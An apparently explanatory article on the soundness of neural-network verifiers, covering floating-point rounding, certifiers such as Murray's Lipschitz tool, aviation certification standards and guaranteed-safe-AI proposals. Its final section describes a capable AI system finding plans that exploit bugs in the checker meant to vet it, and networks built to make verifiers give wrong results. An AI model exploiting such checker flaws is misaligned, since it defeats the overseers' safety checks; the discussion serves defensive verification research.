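Checking a CROWN bound is easier than finding a tight one. For the two upper lines that bounded the small network's output, a checker only has to test each line at the ends of the interval, add the lines and confirm that x cancels. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier set the slopes.

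TorchLean defines a network once, as a graph of operations with a formal semantics, and uses that graph to run, train and check the network. Users can interpret the same graph with real numbers, 32-bit floating point or intervals. An external solver can propose bounds, but Lean has to check them against the graph before they count as a guarantee. George and colleagues acknowledge that the fast code that runs on GPUs remains unproved.

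Other researchers have proved the correctness of parts of verifiers or of the rules verifiers use. Elboher and colleagues cite a 2025 language that lets developers define a verifier's linear approximations and automatically checks whether they are sound. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) covers one component of the verifier VeRAPAk.

### A certifier that allows for rounding

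Proving a complete tool is more realistic if the tool is simple. One simple method uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Let m(x) be the margin by which the predicted class beats another class at input x. If L is a Lipschitz constant for that margin, moving the input by a distance ε changes the margin by at most Lε. The prediction is therefore robust if, for every other class,

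m(x) > L · ε.

If the margin is 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the predicted class still has the highest score.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray published a formally verified certifier based on this test in 2025. It calculates with exact fractions, but its theorem assumes that the network does too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that the certifier could approve inputs that were not robust when the network ran in floating-point arithmetic. Murray took a test image, found a similar one that the network classified differently, and searched between them for a point on the boundary where rounding decided the class. Murray then looked for an input that the certifier declared robust even though this boundary point was within the allowed distance of it.

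The search succeeded on all three image classifiers in the original evaluation. With the 32-bit arithmetic these networks normally use, the distances were far too small to matter to a user. They became meaningful with 16-bit formats, where rounding errors are much larger.

Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin. The new test is

m̂(x) − L · ε − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the computer actually calculates, E_ctr limits the rounding error in that margin, and E_ball limits the error at any other allowed input. To find these limits, the certifier follows the error through the network. If D is the largest possible error after one layer, the largest after the next is

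αD + β,

where α says how much that layer can magnify earlier errors and β covers its own rounding. Suppose every layer can double an earlier error and add 0.001. The limit is 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two, and 0.255 after eight. Real errors partly cancel and rarely grow this fast, so the limit may be far too cautious for deep networks.

The theorem covers only fully connected ReLU networks. It assumes that L is a correct Lipschitz constant and that the computer rounds each result to the nearest representable number and handles very small numbers in the standard way. Overflow would invalidate the error limits, so the certifier first checks that no allowed input can cause it. Murray leaves fused operations, hardware-specific GPU code and processors that replace very small numbers with zero to future work.

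The new certifier rejected every misleading example that Murray had constructed, at least 30 for each combination of network and number format tested. It also certified fewer ordinary test images:

| Test images | Largest change allowed (ε) | Certified assuming real arithmetic | Certified allowing for 32-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% |
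| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% |

Each check took about a millisecond. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because those images contain four times as many numbers, which gives errors more chances to accumulate. Murray recovered some of the loss by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the error at x directly. This can reduce E_ctr but not E_ball, since nobody can run the network on every nearby input. The certifier could not certify any ordinary test images in the 16-bit format float16, so the method currently fails for the formats where rounding is most dangerous.

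### Conservative rounding

As a less demanding precaution, PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards when it runs on a CPU, as Astrée does. This prevents rounding inside the verifier from producing a wrong proof, but Murray points out that the formal guarantee still concerns the network in real arithmetic. The deployed network's own rounding could therefore break the property. For simple networks, Murray's theorem can be used to calculate the extra margin needed to cover this rounding.

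Murray says that ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, does claim soundness for a network's floating-point execution. ERAN takes tens of seconds per image, so the comparison with Murray's certifier used only 100 images per network. ERAN's task was also easier because it covered only some of the image changes that Murray's certifier did. ERAN proved that 99% of the MNIST images, 53% of the Fashion MNIST images and 47% of the CIFAR-10 images were correctly classified and robust. Murray's certifier, with the 64-bit measurement, reached 95%, 79% and 26%. ERAN's soundness claim still assumes a model of the arithmetic, and it may fail if the deployed software departs from that model.

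Other researchers translate the network into C and analyse the resulting program with a verifier that handles floating point. According to Murray, these methods struggle with larger networks because their reasoning is so precise.

### What users still have to trust

In every case, somebody has to check that the query expresses what the user wants. The other assumptions differ:

| Approach | Network file | Arithmetic covered | Running the network | Tool |
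|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with the Imandra checker | The code that turns the file into equations and initial bounds | Real numbers | Not covered | Imandra |
| TorchLean | The import, if the network comes from elsewhere | Real numbers or a model of 32-bit floating point | GPU code not covered | Lean |
| Murray's certifier | The code that reads the weights | Standard floating-point rounding | Must follow that standard | The Python program, Rocq and some axioms about matrices |
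| PyRAT on a CPU | The code that reads the file | Real numbers | Not covered | All of PyRAT |

The first row has a gap that is easy to miss. Before its search begins, Marabou calculates bounds for the units inside the network from the input bounds and includes them in the query. The Imandra theorem assumes these bounds are correct. If a bug made one too narrow, as happened with average pooling in the library behind α,β-CROWN, the checker could accept a valid certificate for the wrong query.

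George and colleagues describe similar dangers in exporting a network from one program to another. The exported file may omit behaviour that didn't occur in the run used to create it, or the two programs may pad the edges of an image differently. A certificate can then be valid for a network that differs from the one people actually run.

### Proofs written with AI

AI systems have written machine-checked proofs about a neural network certifier. Murray developed the theory in conversation with ChatGPT, which produced about 23 pages of detailed proofs that Murray checked by hand. Claude Code then turned them into about 9,000 lines of Rocq over several weeks.

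For comparison, CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in 2009. This comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because Murray could build on an existing library of proofs about rounding errors, and CompCert's proof covers the compiler's own code. Claude Code also wrote Murray's certifier, about 2,000 lines of Python, but the certifier has no machine-checked proof. Murray audited it by hand and compared its real-arithmetic part with the verified certifier of 2025.

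Most of the human work went into checking what the theorems stated. Rocq rejects an invalid proof but accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, if an error in a definition made the set of nearby inputs empty, every network would count as robust and the proof would be trivial. Murray needed many rounds of auditing before the definitions matched the mathematics on paper.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar division of labour for security software written in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proofs. AI agents write the code and its formal annotations, and an automatic prover accepts them or returns an error, often with a counterexample. Further tests compare the programs with official test data and established software such as OpenSSL, because a proof can't reveal a fault that the specification doesn't cover.

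AI may change which parts of a verifier are worth proving correct. Vibecheck's quick development suggests that a fast but unproved search now takes little effort to build. If such a tool also produced certificates, its developers could focus on proving a small checker correct, as Leroy did for CompCert's register allocation.

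## What standard should neural network verifiers meet?

Users of a verifier might want a proof about the network as it runs, a certificate with every verdict, or just an honest list of the tool's assumptions. How much they should require depends on how they use the verdict. Civil aviation has had rules about this since 2011, because manufacturers sometimes use a proof in place of a test.

### What aviation requires of a proof

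DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and DO-333 is its supplement on formal methods. As NASA's *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* explains, these documents let manufacturers count a formal proof towards certification without first justifying it as an alternative method. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus had already used a prover called Caveat in 2002 to check detailed requirements of the A380's software, in place of unit tests, which try out small pieces of a program separately.

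DO-333 sets three conditions for a formal analysis. The notation must have a precise, mathematically defined meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The manufacturer must describe and justify every assumption.

Neural network verifiers would have some trouble with all three. VNN-LIB 2.0 gives queries a formal meaning, but ONNX, the usual format for the networks, still has no formal semantics. The soundness arguments for most verifiers are about real numbers, so they assume there is no rounding error. DO-333 would require the manufacturer to justify that assumption as well as describe it, for instance by showing that rounding errors are too small to matter.

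A proof about source code must also hold for the executable code. Military Embedded Systems notes that using formal methods on executable code requires more justification, particularly if the proof replaces unit tests. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) gives guidance on this question. Manufacturers must still run some tests on the target computer, whatever they have proved. Neural networks raise the same difficulty because the verifier reads an ONNX file, while the aircraft's processor runs optimised code.

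A sound method can have a faulty implementation, so DO-330 covers the tools. A tool needs qualification if it automates or replaces a required step and nobody checks its output. The strictness depends on the harm the tool could do and on how critical the airborne software is, from level A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to level D:

| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
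|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, as a compiler could | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its output also justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL stands for "tool qualification level", and TQL-1 is the strictest. A verifier needs TQL-5 if a team uses it to check robustness and keeps all its other tests. TQL-5 mainly requires testing that the verifier does what the team relies on it to do. If the verifier's proof also lets the team drop other checks on level A software, the verifier needs TQL-4, which adds evidence about how its developers specified and tested it.

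Neither level requires a proof of the tool's code. Astrée has no such proof, and *Relation to safety standards*, from its vendor AbsInt, explains how the analyser's manual and qualification kits cover the data that DO-330 requires. A research project for NASA examined soundness problems that might prevent qualification and simulated the qualification process for two real sets of formal tools.

These rules give developers a practical reason to produce certificates. If a qualified checker confirms every certificate, the verifier's output has been checked, so the large program that searches for proofs may not need qualification. Similarly, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that a tool that uses AI may not need qualification if its users fully and independently verify its output, but should be qualified if they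 rely on the output without doing so.

### Rules written for neural networks

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a trained network, so standards bodies have been writing separate rules.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, deals specifically with formal methods. It distinguishes demonstrating robustness, which statistics can do, from proving it, which requires formal analysis. To claim that a network is stable, a developer must define the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. The claim must hold for every input in the set, so checking the examples in a test set is not enough.

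That minimum list does not include the number format or the hardware. However, the standard also describes the first step of a formal analysis as building a model that captures all possible behaviours of the system. If this description is taken literally, the model has to include rounding, which most verifiers' models don't.

EASA's guidance focuses more on the deployed network. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA calls formal methods a promising way to check robustness in adverse conditions, but says they seem to work only locally, around particular inputs. After training, developers convert the network to another format, perhaps change its arithmetic, and build it into software or hardware. They must then show that the network still has the properties they established earlier, and EASA expects this to require formal methods.

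EASA also asks them to identify differences between the computer used for training and the one used for verification, including differences in mathematical libraries, unless they verify all the properties on the target platform itself. This is close to the distinction between theoretical and practical soundness, but EASA allows agreed tolerances, while Szász and colleagues' definition requires the property to hold for every possible output. EASA adds that GPUs will need their own guidance.

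EASA had already tried formal methods with the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Their ForMuLA project studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for use by maintenance crews on the ground. In its summary of the 2023 report, EASA concludes that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It recommends no particular tool and says the tools need to handle larger problems.

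The aviation industry's own standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first version that covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. Software like the A380's flight control program is at level A, so this version could not justify replacing it with a network. The presentation treats safety in machine learning as performance above set thresholds, so it is unclear how much a proof would count.

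Most of this was still unfinished in late 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | In force since August 2023 |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 published; consultation on a proposed Issue 03 ended in August 2026 |
| EASA's first proposed rules on AI | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft |

In June, EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no human present. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposed rules. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. SAE and EUROCAE had aimed to publish their standard in June 2026, after a first ballot brought in about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the working group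 responsible, now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

### Which guarantee should users insist on?

Szász and colleagues hold that the ultimate goal of verification is to guarantee the safety of deployed networks, so a proof about an idealised network is not enough. This position is hard to fault in principle. The people affected by a network's mistakes don't care whether it would have been right in real arithmetic, and somebody who supplies a malicious network can exploit the difference between the idealised network and the deployed one.

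The main objection is that practical soundness takes much more computation, as Szász and colleagues themselves argue. A guarantee about one environment may also stop holding when somebody updates a GPU library. Avionics engineers can accept this because they fix the hardware and software before certification and repeat the analysis after a change. Someone who runs a network on rented servers may not know which processor it will use next.

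Many developers therefore settle for soundness in real arithmetic, provided that users know about the gap. The `real` type in VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this choice explicit. The best argument for this position is that somebody can deal with rounding separately. Suppose a verifier proves in real arithmetic that f(x) ≥ m for every allowed input x, and another analysis shows that rounding never changes the output by more than e. Any output z that the computer returns then satisfies

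z ≥ f(x) − e ≥ m − e,

so the output is never negative as long as e is no larger than m. The verifier only has to prove a slightly stronger property, and after a change of hardware the user only has to recalculate e.

The weakness is that users may never do the second analysis. If they don't know e, they can conclude from the proof only that the deployed output is probably fine, which they may have believed already. The approach also needs a proof with some margin, and a tool that proves only f(x) ≥ 0 provides none.

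Under both positions, users still have to trust the verifier's code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose basing AI safety on verified guarantees, with a verifier that supplies a proof certificate other people can audit. With a sound checker, a rule requiring certificates would have exposed Marabou's wrong proofs of 2023 without a competitor's counterexample. SV-COMP already requires a confirmed witness in many categories, but VNN-COMP doesn't.

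If VNN-COMP adopted such a rule now, it would exclude most of the leading tools, which are much faster than the version of Marabou that produces certificates. A strict rule could even make users less safe if it left them with no verifier able to handle their network. And a certificate about real arithmetic doesn't account for rounding, so this demand doesn't replace the other two.

Where proof is out of reach, statistics may still be possible. EASA's guidance requires developers to provide "generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse a network may perform in use than it did in development. One classical bound, which EASA quotes, says that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is smaller than

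√((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. If d is a million and N is ten million, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.55. A network with no errors in training could then be wrong more than half the time. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful for neural networks.

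Fresh test data works better. If a network makes no mistakes on N independent inputs drawn from its working conditions, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, however large the network is. Three million tests without a mistake would support an error rate below one in a million. The advantage over a robustness proof is that this bound applies to the inputs the network will meet in use, not just those near a few chosen images.

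But the estimate's accuracy depends on the sample, and it doesn't protect against someone who deliberately picks the worst input. Strong attacks failed to find Zhou and colleagues' hidden counterexamples, so random sampling would almost certainly have missed them too. A tool that relies on sampling can still be useful if it reports a probability, but it should not report "the property holds" as if it had a proof.

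### One robustness verdict with its assumptions

The soundiness manifesto asked researchers to name their unsound choices, explain the effects and measure them. Here is how that might look for a made-up verdict. A verifier reports that a network on a delivery drone is robust around image 17, which shows a landing pad. The full report could state:

| Assumption | In this case | How the verdict could fail |
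|---|---|---|
| Query | Each colour value may change by up to 1/255; "landing pad" must win by at least 0.01 | The drone meets a larger change, such as a shadow |
| Number format | The proof uses real numbers; the drone uses 32-bit floating point | Rounding changes the result |
| Order of operations | Not modelled; the drone's library may add in any order | A different order gives a different sum |
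| Unsupported operators | None; the tool rejects a network that contains one | The tool ignores or misreads a layer |
| Tolerance | The tool accepts a bound only if it exceeds 0.01, with no allowance for near misses | A bound just short of the requirement counts as a proof |
| Solver | A named version, running in 64-bit floating point without outward rounding | The solver wrongly reports that no counterexample exists |
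| Hardware and software | Verified on a desktop GPU; runs on the drone's own chip | The chip or its library computes something else |

The operators row should be the easiest to get right. A JavaScript analyser can't always tell what `eval` will run, but a network file lists all its operations, so a verifier can reject the ones it doesn't support, as Astrée rejects unsupported C. The average-pooling bug shows that checking an operation's name is not quite enough. The tools treated that layer as supported, but they also needed to check its settings.

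Ignoring rounding is harder to excuse with a disclosure. Livshits and colleagues objected to calling an analysis "sound modulo eval" when most of the programs it targets use `eval`. Similarly, every network that runs in floating point may round, so "sound except for rounding" would exclude something from every verdict, and users can't judge how much without a number.

The drone's developers could measure the effect of rounding. Suppose they run a million altered versions of image 17 on the drone's chip, repeat the calculations in much higher precision, and find that the winning margin never differs by more than 0.00003. The verifier proved a margin of 0.01, so rounding would have to be over 300 times worse than anything they observed to reverse the decision. As with missing methods in call graphs, testing gives only a lower limit on the worst case, and a maliciously designed network might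 show no large rounding error on any of the million images. For a network the developers trained themselves, though, this measurement is much better than only stating that the proof assumes real arithmetic. It doesn't address possible errors in the solver, which would require a certificate or a second tool.

### When a false proof is worse than a missed bug

"In Defense of Soundiness" mostly defends tools that look for bugs. If such a tool misses an error, its users are usually no worse off than without it. A false proof can leave them worse off, because they may stop looking for errors.

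Suppose that 50 of a network's required properties are false, and that the team's tests would catch half of the errors a tool misses. A bug finder reports 40 of the 50 and the tests catch 5 more, so 5 remain. An unsound verifier also finds counterexamples for 40, but it wrongly reports the other 10 as proved. The team skips the tests for proved properties, so all 10 errors remain. Both tools find 40 errors, so the difference comes entirely from the skipped tests. DO-178C similarly requires a higher qualification level for a tool whose output justifies dropping other checks.

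The contrast is less sharp in practice. Users of a bug finder may also feel reassured when it reports nothing, and a careful team may keep its tests after a proof. People can also use a verifier as a bug finder. For example, EASA suggests searching for inputs that cause a network to make errors and adding them to the training data. An unsound verifier does little harm here, since anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network. The same tool might therefore be acceptable in development but not as evidence for certification, much as Meyer's dead-code analysis was harmless in a style checker but dangerous in a compiler.

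### A sound answer to the wrong question

Some people may doubt that soundness is worth so much effort when nobody can write down what the network is supposed to do. ISO/IEC 24029-2 acknowledges this difficulty. It describes robustness properties as proxies and states that a local guarantee does not extend to other examples in the data set.

Robustness can be a poor proxy for correct behavior. A network that labels every image "landing pad" is perfectly robust around every picture of a landing pad, and a sound verifier would prove this. The usual practice of testing robustness only on correctly classified images would not expose the fault, because it excludes all the images the network gets wrong. The fault shows up only if the report also gives the network's accuracy. Robustness to small changes in each pixel also doesn't cover snow on the pad, which is the kind of condition EASA wants developers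 to consider.

This objection is a good reason to work on specifications and realistic tests, which for image classifiers may well achieve more than a better verifier. It is a weaker reason to tolerate false proofs. Anyone who reads a robustness property can see that it leaves out snow, but users can't correct for a layer the tool mishandled, because the tool outputs "verified" whether or not the proof is correct.

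The objection is also much weaker when the inputs have a physical meaning. ISO/IEC gives collision avoidance as a case where developers can define properties over all valid inputs. For the bearing in the ForMuLA project, an engineer could reasonably require that more wear never increase the predicted remaining life. A false proof of such a property would hide a violation of something people want.

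### What would guaranteed safe AI require of a verifier?

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving verification a much larger role. They argue that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as systems that already have to meet strict safety standards. Above some level of risk or capability, they say, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety.

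Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, so it can be either an absolute proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

No current verifier comes close to doing this for a large language model. But the framework doesn't always require verifying the large network itself. The AI system could instead propose a plan or a small control program, along with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker could accept or reject it. The AI system would then be untrusted, like CompCert's register allocator.

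The checker must be more reliable in this arrangement than in ordinary use. A bug that affects one query in a million hardly matters if the queries are chosen independently of the bug. But a capable AI system that searches for plans the checker will accept might find the ones that exploit the bug, even if nobody intended this. Szász and colleagues showed that people can build networks that cause verifiers to give wrong results in a similar way. A good record in competitions would therefore be weak evidence that such a checker is reliable, and a machine-checked proof of its code would be very valuable.

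Critics mostly doubt the other two parts. Andrew Dickson, for example, argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world accurately enough for proofs to give strong guarantees about it. If that is right, even a flawless verifier would certify safety only in a simplified model of the world. The verifier must be sound whether or not he is right, because an unsound one would not establish safety even in that model.
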